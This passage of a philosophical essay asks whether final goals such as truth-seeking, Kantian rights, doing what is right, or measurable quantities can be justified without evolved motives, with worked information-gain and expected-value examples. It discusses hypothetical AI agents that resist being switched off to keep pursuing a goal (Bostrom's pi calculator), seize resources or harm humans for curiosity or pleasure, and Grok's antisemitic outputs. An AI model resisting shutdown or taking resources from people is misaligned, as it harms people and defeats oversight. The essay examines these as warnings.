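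They therefore tested whether people would give something up for the answers. Ten students had 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, so buying one answer meant missing another. Another twenty had to wait 5 to 25 seconds for each answer but could skip it. Of these 30 students, 28 were more willing to spend tokens or wait when they were more curious. In a separate experiment, 12 students came back after 11 to 16 days for a memory test. Among the questions they had first got wrong, they remembered more of the answers they had been curious about.

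Curiosity was strongest when students thought they had about an even chance of being right. Kang and colleagues explain this by an "information gap", the difference between what someone knows and wants to know. People who know nothing about a subject may not notice a gap, and people who are sure of the answer don't have one. But the correlation between curiosity and uncertainty was only 0.44, so uncertainty accounted for about a fifth of the variation in curiosity. The rest presumably came partly from random variation in the ratings and partly from how interesting the students found each subject.

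Curiosity is easy to explain by evolution, because animals can't know in advance which facts will be useful. A rat that explores a barn when it isn't hungry will know where to run when a cat appears. The neuroscientists Wang and Hayden propose that curiosity exists to motivate this kind of learning, in which an animal maps its surroundings without any immediate reward. They think it reflects strong evolutionary pressure to seek large amounts of information. The animal experiments fit this account but don't establish it, and the Zuckerman Institute treats it as one possibility among several.

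If the account is right, people's desire for truth did not arise independently of evolved motives. The objection Kahane raised about pain can also be raised against the justification for that desire. The objection casts doubt on the feeling that discoveries are worth making for their own sake, but it doesn't make the discoveries themselves any less likely to be true.

### A goal measured in bits

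The goal of seeking truth can be defined mathematically, without the human drive behind it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau started from AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that learns about its environment and tries to maximize its reward. He argued that AIXI isn't fully autonomous, and proposed an agent that needs no teacher or arbitrary rewards. Its goal is to explore its world as thoroughly as possible.

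Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, developed a version for worlds that involve chance. The agent begins with a set of hypotheses about its world and gives each one a probability. It updates these probabilities after every observation, and it chooses the actions from which it expects to learn most. How much it learns is its information gain, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as the agent's entropy before an observation minus its entropy afterwards. Entropy measures uncertainty. As *AIXIjs* (2017) explains, if the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

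H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of uncertainty is the bit. An agent that gives each of two hypotheses a probability of one half has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an agent that is certain has none.

Suppose that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and the agent can flip it once. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Before the flip, the agent's entropy is 1 bit.
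2. The chance of tails is ½ × ½ = ¼. Tails would prove that the coin is fair, leaving 0 bits.
3. The chance of heads is ¾. The probability that the coin has two heads would then rise to ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔, leaving an entropy of about 0.92 bits.
4. The expected entropy after the flip is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits.
5. The expected information gain is 1 − 0.69 ≈ 0.31 bits.

Tails would give the agent a full bit of information and heads only 0.08 bits, but heads is three times as likely. After ten heads in a row, only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the agent would do better to investigate something else.

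This definition doesn't mention pleasure, curiosity or human beings, so the goal is independent in content. Orseau and colleagues show that an agent with this goal avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, behaviour that people might attribute to evolved caution. The agent avoids traps because it couldn't learn much more about the rest of the world from inside one, so it doesn't need to be afraid of them.

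However, the amount of information in a flip depends on what the agent believed beforehand. If it had given a two-headed coin only a 1 per cent chance, it would expect to gain about 0.01 bits. If it had never considered a two-headed coin, it would gain nothing from the flip, even after fifty heads in a row. Someone has to decide which hypotheses the agent starts with and what probability it gives each one.

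Orseau and colleagues focus on an agent that considers every hypothesis a computer could in principle work out. Its starting probabilities are based on a formula by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which favours hypotheses that shorter programs can express. This general rule replaces an arbitrary list, but it still needs a defence. People may prefer simple theories partly because of how they evolved, which was also a difficulty for Street's use of simplicity. Although that preference isn't part of the formula, a person who recommends the formula may be relying on it.

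### Why surprise is the wrong measure

Rewarding an agent for seeing things it didn't expect would partly reward it for chance results, not just for learning. The surprise of an observation that had probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. In the coin example, tails has 2 bits of surprise and heads about 0.42, which gives an average of 0.81 when weighted by probability. But the agent expects to learn only 0.31 bits about the coin. The remaining 0.50 comes from the possibility that the coin is fair, in which case no amount of knowledge would have allowed the agent to predict the result.

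The difference matters much more when the agent finds a screen of random noise. Suppose the screen has 100 squares, each equally likely to be black or white in every frame, and the agent already knows this. Every frame has 100 bits of surprise because all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are equally likely. But no frame changes the probability of any hypothesis about the world, so the information gain is zero.

| What the agent observes | Average surprise | Part due to chance | Information gain |
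|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that is fair or has two heads | 0.81 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Coin that has two heads or two tails | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Screen of known random noise | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

An agent rewarded for surprise would watch the screen forever, because knowing that the screen is random doesn't help it predict the next frame, and nothing else nearby is likely to surprise it as much. An agent rewarded for information gain would watch only until it was confident that the pattern was random.

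*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same weakness in entropy-seeking agents. Noise distracts them from working out what kind of environment they are in. The problem disappears when nothing is left to chance. If the coin must have either two heads or two tails, everything surprising about a flip is also informative. The paper reports that both kinds of agent eventually do as well as possible, by their own standards, in any computable world without randomness.

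These results show that "seek the truth" can be defined precisely, and that a slight change in the definition can produce an agent that watches a flickering screen forever. They are about idealised agents, and they leave open whether a real machine could be motivated by such a goal without evolved drives.

### Stich's rival standards

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the American philosopher Stephen Stich argued that people who care about truth wrongly assume it is clear what makes a belief true. He treated a belief as a brain state that can be true or false only if there is some way to match it with a possible state of the world. People make these matches by intuition, but Stich argued that many other ways are possible.

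Suppose the people in a village believe that Old Tom built their bridge. Parents have passed the name down to their children, and it originally belonged to a miller called Tom who never built anything. But almost everything else the villagers believe about Old Tom fits a forgotten stonemason called Giles, who did build the bridge. Their belief is false if it is about the man the name originally belonged to, but true if it is about the man who best fits what they believe.

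Stich thinks people inherit their standard for what counts as true from their culture, and perhaps partly from their biology, without comparing it to the alternatives. He asks why anyone who knew this would want beliefs that are true by that standard rather than correct by another. He doubts that many people would value truth for its own sake once they understood what it was, though he doesn't recommend believing falsehoods. He thinks people should judge ways of thinking by how well they lead to whatever people value.

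One reply is that a curious villager wants to know who built the bridge and doesn't care how anyone scores her beliefs. If a historian tells her about the miller and the mason, she has learned everything she wanted to know, even if philosophers still disagree about whether her old belief was true. She values knowing about the two men and the bridge, which is compatible with both standards.

Stich could answer that her new beliefs are also brain states and need interpreting just as much as the old one. But this difficulty affects every goal. A father's wish for his daughter to recover is about her only on some interpretation, and he could have had a goal about her recovering* instead. Nobody takes this as a reason for him to stop wanting her to recover. Stich's own standard relies on what people value, so he would have to interpret their thoughts too.

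The objection is more damaging to someone who defends truth by saying that its value is obvious, because anyone brought up to use a different standard might find the value of truth* just as obvious. Third-factor replies have a similar problem, since they could defend the values of Street's social insects as easily as those of humans. Still, inheriting a standard doesn't by itself make it bad, and Stich has to show that people who care about how things are would be indifferent between that standard and its rivals.

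A knowledge-seeking agent avoids part of this problem because its hypotheses assign probabilities to observations, and defining it doesn't involve interpreting sentences or names. But the mathematical definition doesn't specify which electrical states in a machine count as the agent's probabilities, so anyone who built one would have to decide.

### Trivial truths

A more ordinary objection is that most truths aren't worth knowing. In Kahane's example, a man counts every blade of grass in his garden and learns a new truth with each one. If truth is valuable for its own sake, he seems to be spending his time well. Most people think he is wasting his time and that someone studying gravity isn't, so they must be using some value other than truth. It might be usefulness, beauty or human interest, and evolved motives probably influence all of these.

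A defender of truth can say that even trivial truths have a little value, but that a man who spends an afternoon counting grass could have used the time better. This explains why it would be foolish to count grass instead of feeding one's children, but not why one inquiry can be so much more worthwhile than another that takes the same effort.

A more promising answer is that some truths contain more than others. A law of gravity covers planets, tides and falling apples, while the number of blades of grass in one garden covers little beyond that garden. Truth-seekers who want as much truth as possible could then prefer the law without appealing to usefulness or human interest. Information gain looks like a way to make this precise.

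Bits don't measure importance, though. If a stranger's phone number has seven random digits, learning it yields about 23 bits. Learning whether there is life on other planets yields at most 1 bit on average, because the answer can only be yes or no. That limit includes everything the answer would imply about biology, since a yes-or-no answer can't reduce uncertainty about the world as a whole by more than 1 bit on average. An agent that plans ahead might still prefer to know about life, because a yes would lead to further discoveries, but it might well choose phone numbers if it could read a million of them in the same time.

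An agent that ignores a noisy screen could still become absorbed in stored noise, such as a warehouse of hard disks full of random digits that never change. The digits on the screen disappear and don't help the agent predict what comes next, but the digits on a disk are facts about the world. Once the agent has read a disk, it can predict what it will see if it reads the disk again. A trillion unknown random decimal digits contain about 3.3 trillion bits of information, though a human scientist would find them boring.

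Another possible answer is that truth only has to be the standard for judging answers, and people can use other values to choose the questions. A historian may choose to study her home town because she loves it, and then try to find out what really happened there, even if it embarrasses her family. This seems close to how people behave, since the students in the trivia experiments wanted correct answers but wanted some much more than others. If this is right, though, the complete goal includes the values used to choose the questions, so it depends on evolved motives even if the standard doesn't.

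### Musk's maximally curious AI

Elon Musk proposed truth-seeking as an ultimate goal for artificial intelligence when he introduced his company xAI in 2023. He wanted an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" and tried to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because a world with humanity is more interesting than one without it, just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since people would then have to decide whose morality to use.

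The blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), values curiosity and thinks Musk's goal of understanding the universe would be an admirable one for an AI, but he objects to making it the only one. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. He argues that a curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group.

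Even an AI that began by studying happy people might not continue for long. Alexander mentions scientists who made colonies of contented rats, saw what happened, and went back to experiments that were much worse for the rats. The coin example shows why an AI would be likely to move on too if its goal were information gain. Each observation leaves less to learn, so eventually the AI would learn more from almost anything unfamiliar than from another century of human flourishing. It might also learn more efficiently by scanning people and simulating them than by keeping them alive.

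Some of Alexander's other examples depend on how one defines curiosity. He suggests that an AI might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex. This is a danger for an agent that seeks surprise or complexity, but not for one that knows the noise is random and seeks information gain. He also imagines an AI that destroys the solar system to be certain of every fact about it. That AI aims to eliminate uncertainty, like the man who avoids mistakes by believing almost nothing. An agent rewarded for learning would have less reason to destroy the solar system, because that would leave less to learn about. But Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some boring thing that satisfies them extremely well, and the warehouse of random digits supports this.

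His other main objection is that nobody knew how to give an AI exactly the goal they intended. Developers can reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, but several goals could produce that behaviour during training. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that xAI's chatbot Grok has since illustrated the problem. After xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

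Grok's behaviour is evidence about how hard it is to install a goal, not about whether truth would be a good one. But *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that a superintelligent AI that really valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people use a lot of resources that the AI could use to discover more truths.

Musk's answer depends on the claim that people are interesting. Alexander would like to think that humans are objectively more interesting than moon rocks, since they are harder to predict and behave in more complex ways. But he worries that the most complex thing about people might be how their fingerprints form. An AI could then grow a trillion fingers in vats and take no interest in music, friendship or food. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify which facts about people matter, and they would again have to decide whose idea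 of what matters to use.

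## Goals that reason itself is said to require

An AI's designers wouldn't have to decide whose idea of what matters to use if reason required the same ends of everyone. Several philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant think it does. They start with an agent who acts for some purpose, whatever it is, and try to show that she is already committed to certain ends or principles, which she can't reject without contradicting herself.

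If an argument of this kind works, its justification doesn't depend on natural selection. Selection may explain why people have their particular purposes, but the conclusion would follow from having any purposes at all, just as the proof about prime numbers is sound whatever led the boy to learn it. The argument would also answer Street's objection that nobody can reason to a conclusion about value without an evaluative premise, because the agent supplies that premise herself when she decides that something is worth doing. Sidgwick's appeal to self-evidence, by contrast, gives a careful person who doubts his principles no reason to accept them.

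### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his reasoning from the agent's own point of view. In outline, she thinks:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
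2. I regard that purpose as good, in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. I can't expect to achieve my purposes, whatever they are, without freedom and well-being.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
5. So I must have freedom and well-being.
6. So other people ought not to interfere with them, which means that I have a right to them.
7. What entitles me to claim this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
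8. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

In step 2, "good" means worth doing in the agent's view, not morally good, so a burglar can think that stealing the silver is good. Freedom means controlling what one does by one's own unforced choice, so violence, deception or addiction can take it away. Gewirth uses "well-being" more narrowly than the theories of welfare do, to cover what people need to act successfully, from life, health and food to education and self-esteem.

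Gewirth claims that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights, not that the rights follow from the fact that agents need things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the distinction makes no practical difference, because an agent who must accept a principle has as good a reason as there could be to follow it. She would have to avoid interfering with other people's freedom and well-being, and to help those who can't secure them on their own when she could do so without a comparable loss to herself.

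The most disputed move is from the "must" in step 5, which expresses a need, to the "ought" in step 6, which makes a demand on someone else. Suppose two farmers depend on the same well in a drought, and it holds enough water for only one. Each can think "I must have that water" and do everything possible to get it, without thinking the other is wrong to try too.

Gewirth's supporters defend the move by arguing that denying step 6 leads to a contradiction. *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives the steps. If other people have no duty to leave my freedom and well-being alone, they may take them away. It is then permissible for me not to have them, which seems to conflict with my view that I must have them.

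But the example of the farmers shows there need not be a conflict. If "they may take it" means only that they have no duty to refrain, a farmer can accept this and still say that she needs the water and will fight for it. If it means that she has to find the outcome acceptable, she will deny it, but she can do so without believing that her rival has a duty to refrain.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) translates Gewirth's argument into formal logic and tests it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs. The conclusion follows, but only with premises that Gewirth had not stated, which helps to locate the difficulty. One of these premises is that if something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible. Another is that someone has successfully interfered with a person's freedom exactly when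 that person can no longer have it.

The most important premise here is roughly that if an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case. This "ought" isn't tied to anyone in particular. Once we accept that the agent's freedom ought to exist in this sense, little more is needed to conclude that nobody ought to prevent it. A farmer who rejects step 6 would also reject this premise and say only that *she* ought to try to get the water. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't set out to defend Gewirth, and their proof shows what someone has to believe to reach his conclusion without showing that anyone must believe it.

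Step 8 raises a further problem. If I claim a right because of my own interest in succeeding, consistency requires me to admit that you can make the same claim because of yours, but it doesn't obviously require me to give your claim any weight when I decide what to do.

White writes in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* that Gewirth's work has received very little attention since 2000. One exception is Kornai's 2014 proposal, described by Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, to use the principle to make advanced AI safe. Under this proposal, an AI that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. But if step 6 fails, the AI could, without contradicting itself, conclude that it needs freedom and resources and take them from people who need them too.

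Even if the argument succeeded, it would only limit how agents pursue their goals. Someone who respected everyone's rights could still have making paperclips as her ultimate goal.

### Korsgaard's argument from choice to humanity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers an argument that would supply an end and not just a limit. Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures that became a book in 1996, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity for its own sake. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

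1. A human being can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. She therefore can't act until she treats something as a reason.
3. What she treats as a reason depends on a view of who she is, under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
4. She could give up any particular view of this kind, but if she gave up all of them, she would have no reasons and couldn't act.
5. She needs some such view because she is human, meaning a being that reflects on its desires.
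6. So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value her own humanity.

Korsgaard calls the view of oneself in step 3 a practical identity. A woman may think of herself as a psychiatrist, for example, and refuse to repeat what a patient told her because psychiatrists don't do that. Even someone who acts on every passing desire has a practical identity, because he treats each desire as a reason.

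To support the later steps, Korsgaard describes someone who says that people should see themselves as members of particular communities, not as human beings in general. If he argues that people's lives are meaningless without such ties, he is arguing on behalf of everyone. He already thinks it matters that human beings get what they need, and he didn't get that value from his own community.

Any reflective creature would have "humanity" in this sense, even one descended from lions, so the end could be stated without mentioning the desires that happen to be common among people. Korsgaard extends her argument to other animals. She thinks that people must also value their animal nature, because their reflective nature depends on it, and that an animal's cries can give a person a reason to help it.

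The last step is open to doubt, because a thing can be the source of a value without having that value. A collector's wish for a rare stamp makes the stamp expensive without making the collector expensive. In a later restatement, *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says that people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, and in doing so express the value they necessarily place on themselves. That may be true of the collector, but a man who thinks he is worthless can still feed his cat because he thinks the cat matters. Korsgaard would presumably answer that he at least trusts his judgement about the cat, but such trust seems a good deal less than valuing himself as an end.

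Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone doesn't require someone who values her own humanity to value anyone else's. I can grant that your humanity gives you reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, without accepting that yours gives me any. She tries to supply the missing step by arguing that reasons can't be private.

Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about language. Suppose I invent a word, "S", for a sensation that nobody else could ever identify, and the only test of whether I'm having it is that I feel like saying "S". Then I can never use the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like meanings in this respect. On her view, calling something a reason lays down a rule that someone could break, and if I can bind myself by such a rule, I must be able to bind you in the same way.

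Her examples are more persuasive than the comparison. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me, and you will probably feel you owe me an excuse. If you are tormenting me and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you, you will realise that you would resent it. You would think the other person was obliged to stop because of what he was doing to *you*, but you would think this because you are a person, and I am one too.

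An egoist can say that these examples show only how easily people give in to each other. Korsgaard replies that an egoist would have to hear other people's words as mere noise, which is impossible for anyone who knows the language. But someone can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him. Wittgenstein's argument may show that reasons must be communicable, but an egoist can communicate his reasons too.

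One would also expect natural selection to make social animals feel that they have to answer a call or a cry. Korsgaard herself says that human beings are "social animals in a deep way". If her argument relies on that feeling, it depends on an evolved disposition, and an agent from a solitary species might understand every word of a plea without feeling any need to reply.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch, who gave the third-factor reply based on survival, raised a more general objection in a 2006 paper called *Agency, Shmagency*. Suppose that being an agent requires valuing humanity, or some other commitment that philosophers find in the idea of action. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks this commitment and doesn't mind not counting as an agent. If philosophers tell her that she isn't really acting, she can ask why she should care about acting rather than doing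 what shmagents do.

Chess illustrates the objection. Someone who doesn't try to checkmate her opponent's king isn't really playing chess, but that gives her no reason to try if she would rather arrange the pieces in pretty patterns.

Defenders of the Kantian strategy, such as Luca Ferrero, reply that agency differs from chess because nobody can opt out of it. A chess player can quit and do something else, but doing something else is still an exercise of agency. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, and so is already an agent. Even a person who decides to end her life makes that decision as an agent.

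Enoch answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may have no reason to care whether he wins. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the prisoner can judge the game by other things he wants, such as going home, while nobody has wants that lie outside agency. Still, an assumption isn't necessarily true just because people can't act without making it.

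The reply is most convincing when agency is defined as requiring very little. It is hard to imagine anyone acting without some purpose and some concern for the means to it. But the more philosophers include in agency, the easier it becomes to do without it. A burglar can plan, weigh risks, learn from mistakes and keep his tools in good order without valuing his victims' humanity. If this means he isn't fully an agent, he seems to manage well without full agency.

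### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard made a related objection to Korsgaard in 1999. According to Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Gibbard thought there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, who aims to maximise suffering in the world. Street agrees, and because she thinks reasons depend on an agent's own values, she accepts that this Caligula would have a reason to torture people. On her view, everyone else could have excellent reasons to stop him, but he wouldn't be making a mistake in reasoning.

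Street doesn't think coherence is easy to achieve. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Street fills in the details with a woman called Hortense, who schedules an operation for a Tuesday and forgoes anaesthetic to save a little money. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, and she no longer looks like one person with an unusual preference.

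But Street also describes a creature for whom indifference to future Tuesdays makes sense. Because of its odd evolutionary history, it still feels pain on Tuesdays but minds it no more than the Buddha would. It can plan for painful Tuesdays without conflict. Coherence therefore rules out Hortense because her preferences conflict, not because such indifference is irrational in itself.

Caligula seems to have no such conflict. He wants people to suffer, will still want it tomorrow, and chooses efficient means. Kantians answer that he is less coherent than he looks, because he treats his own choice of an end as enough to make it worth pursuing but denies that his victims' choices count for anything. They also argue that when his victims beg him to stop, he can't hear their words as mere noise.

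He doesn't need to, though. He enjoys the begging because he knows what it means. He can also admit that his victims have reasons to escape, and Korsgaard thinks consistency can't make him admit more than that. A Kantian can insist that he has a reason to stop and is ignoring it, but without a better argument that reasons are shared, this just contradicts Street.

### Doing whatever is right

A person who can't say what reason requires could still adopt the goal "do whatever is objectively right". This goal mentions no human feeling or preference. It also doesn't specify what is right, so an agent can commit to it before knowing what it requires.

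The goal "do the right thing" doesn't mention feelings, but pursuing it might be entirely about them, for example if the right thing is to produce as much pleasure as possible. If evaluative realism is false, the goal doesn't refer to anything the agent could pursue.

Petersen argues that a highly intelligent agent might become ethical even if nobody gave it that goal. He points out that the paperclip maximiser's task is vague. It leaves open whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if it can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the agent would have to work out for itself what its final goal is.

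Petersen argues that an agent can rationally revise its ultimate goal by looking for coherence among its beliefs and its possible goals, which guides it without being a goal itself. This is meant to solve an apparent dilemma. If the agent judges its goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, any change is arbitrary. Petersen thinks people revise their goals this way too, and that Scrooge didn't just find a better means to something he had always wanted when he came to value warmth over money.

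Petersen's argument next relies on how easily software can be copied. An agent that plans ahead wants its future selves to share its goals, but when it can split into several copies, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks the agent would likewise see itself as a descendant of its designers, and so take their purposes into account. It would then notice that people want paperclips for holding paper. If its designer was a madwoman taking revenge on an office supply shop, the agent would look beyond her to the people whose goals had influenced hers. Eventually it would look for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen says plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

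The step from descendants to designers is doubtful. An agent that wants its present goals to survive has a reason to influence its successors, but not to adopt its predecessors' goals. A daughter can know exactly what career her parents planned for her and choose another without incoherence. The coherent Caligula is also a problem here, because he considers everyone's goals in order to frustrate them.

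Petersen admits that a goal might be simple enough to need no learning, as when someone specifies a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly. He also notes that claims that are each plausible can be much less plausible together. If an argument has six steps, and each is 82 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold is 0.82⁶, or about 0.30. Petersen puts the probability that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, though he doesn't calculate it this way.

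His agent would also draw on evolved motives, because the goals it would have to fit together include human ones, which natural selection strongly influenced.

### Häggström's tall order

The mathematician Olle Häggström is more doubtful that moral facts would redirect an agent with some other goal. His 2021 paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies to Müller and Cannon, who had suggested that a machine clever enough to reason about ethics would see that killing everyone to achieve its goal was wrong.

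Häggström agrees that the machine could think about the question. It could work out, for instance, that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments many times over, or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. But if all it wants is to win at the board game Go, it can accept these facts and carry on. For morality to change its goal, he argues, three things must all be true:

- There are objective moral truths.
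- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but doesn't rule it out, and he concedes that his case against it is partly circular, because he assumes that an agent can have a final goal that stays fixed whatever it learns. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) gives even someone who accepts the other conditions a reason to doubt the third. People break moral rules they recognise, which they can't do with physical laws, so knowing an obligation doesn't force anyone to act on it.

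An agent whose ultimate goal is to do what is right doesn't need the third condition, because once it knows what is right, its goal gives it a reason to act. This is an advantage of the indirect goal, but the first two conditions still have to hold, and people might not like the result. Häggström discusses a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the right thing is to maximise pleasure, a machine should convert all the matter it can reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested giving almost the whole accessible universe to this project but keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals. Someone who fully accepted that maximising pleasure is right would have no reason to make that exception, and the wish to make it plausibly evolved.

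### How to recognise the right answer

Bostrom also described a way for an agent to act while it is unsure which values are correct. It gives each possible utility function a probability of being the right one and takes the average. In symbols, the value of an action A is

V(A) = Σ P(Uᵢ is correct) × Uᵢ(A)

Suppose an agent could make people happier by breaking a promise. It considers only two theories, that happiness alone counts and that keeping promises counts for more, and initially gives each a probability of one half. It also assumes that it can score both theories on a common scale, though this is difficult.

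| Action | Value if only happiness counts | Value if promises count for more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the promise | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep the promise | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The agent keeps the promise, but would break it if the probability of the happiness theory rose above about 57 per cent. To do better than guess, it needs evidence about which theory is correct.

Suppose the agent asks people about breaking the promise, and most think it would be wrong. If moral intuitions track the truth, this is useful evidence. The agent might think that such a result has a 90 per cent chance if promises do count for more, and a 30 per cent chance if they don't. The probability of the promise theory would then rise from 0.5 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. But if selection and upbringing would have made people disapprove whichever theory was correct, the chance is 90 per cent in both cases, and the probability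 stays at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. More opinions of the same kind wouldn't change it.

Sekatskaya compares moral truths to mathematical ones, which humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all discover, though she leaves open how anyone would discover moral truths. The comparison works best for proofs, since anyone who accepts a set of axioms can check what follows from them, but moral disagreements are often about the axioms themselves. Lion philosophers and human philosophers could check each other's reasoning, find no errors, and still disagree about whether killing a rival's cubs is wrong.

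An agent could judge theories only by their simplicity and consistency, but "maximise paperclips" is consistent and far simpler than any morality that people have seriously defended. It could instead use only the intuitions that evolution doesn't explain, but Kahane's argument about pain suggests that those might favour a life of contemplation over the relief of agony. Or it could trust the intuitions that survive careful reflection, but it would then be using evolved judgements to assess other evolved judgements.

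Bostrom's method needs a "value criterion", a rule for judging which utility function is right. Petersen calls it a mystery how anyone could specify this rule in detail. The designers would have to choose it before the agent had discovered anything about what is right, so they couldn't base their choice on the agent's discoveries.

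## Goals stated in physical or mathematical terms

Goals are easiest to state without mentioning evolved motives when they refer to quantities that an agent could measure or calculate without consulting anyone's feelings. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible only needs to count them, while one that wants to do whatever is right needs a rule for recognising the right answer.

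People have proposed such goals for different purposes. Writers on artificial intelligence use the goals of making paperclips and calculating digits of pi to show that a very intelligent agent could pursue something worthless, and nobody recommends these goals. Several writers recommend goals based on entropy or complexity. Others describe agents that keep their options open, mainly to explain or produce intelligent behaviour. Robin Hanson's argument about reproduction is a prediction. Horrifying results are an objection to recommending a goal, but not to using it as a warning or predicting that someone will adopt it.

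### Digits, paperclips and diamonds

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines artificial agents whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate decimal places of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks such agents would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

Pi has an exact definition, and one formula for it is

π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

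The agent's goal is to calculate as many correct digits of pi as possible. Pi has no last digit, so the agent would always have a use for more computers and electricity. Bostrom argues that agents with almost any final goal have reasons to stay in existence and to prevent changes to that goal. The agent would therefore resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't calculate digits when it is off.

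This goal is problematic because there seems to be no reason to want the digits. A mathematician might want a few trillion of them to test a conjecture, but she would be acting out of curiosity and would eventually have enough.

Vidal and Delahaye propose in *Universal Ethics* that the good is whatever preserves or increases "organised complexity", which they measure by the computer scientist Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth. The logical depth of a string of digits is how long the shortest program that produces it takes to run. A million zeros have little depth because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits also have little depth, because the shortest program just contains the digits and prints them. The first million digits of pi have a large depth, and so score well on this value, because the program is short but has to do a lot of calculating.

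This measure avoids the problem of the warehouse full of random disks, which would fascinate an agent that seeks information gain. Vidal and Delahaye also prefer it to measures based on energy. Making an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy, for example, but the ingot isn't complex. They argue that living things, symphonies and scientific theories have great depth because each results from a long history of interaction, which Vidal and Delahaye treat as a kind of computation.

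Still, an agent that wanted as much logical depth as possible might find that running long calculations took fewer resources than looking after orchestras. Vidal and Delahaye could object that this misses what is valuable about a symphony, but they would then be relying on something other than depth. Although the goal's content is independent of human motives, their case for it already relies on those motives. They begin with the observation that people intuitively want to keep complex things that took a long time to make, and they expect a universal ethics to justify values that human societies share.

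The paperclip maximiser tries to maximise the number of paperclips that will ever exist in the part of the universe it can affect. It would turn all the metal it could reach into paperclips, including metal in hospitals and bridges. Petersen's questions about staples and microscopic clips show that this quantity is less definite than it looks.

Diamond is easier to define, because it is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others in a regular lattice. An agent could aim to maximise the number of carbon atoms with four such bonds. Atoms on the surface of a diamond have fewer bonds to other carbon atoms, so the agent would prefer one huge diamond to many small ones. It would also want the carbon in forests and animals, including the roughly 13 kilograms in a 70-kilogram person. A more exact definition removes most of the vagueness, but it doesn't make diamonds worth more than forests.

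### Resisting entropy and producing it

The entropy of a physical system measures how many microscopic arrangements of its parts are compatible with how it looks from outside. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is

S = k ln W

where k is a constant named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease, apart from tiny chance fluctuations.

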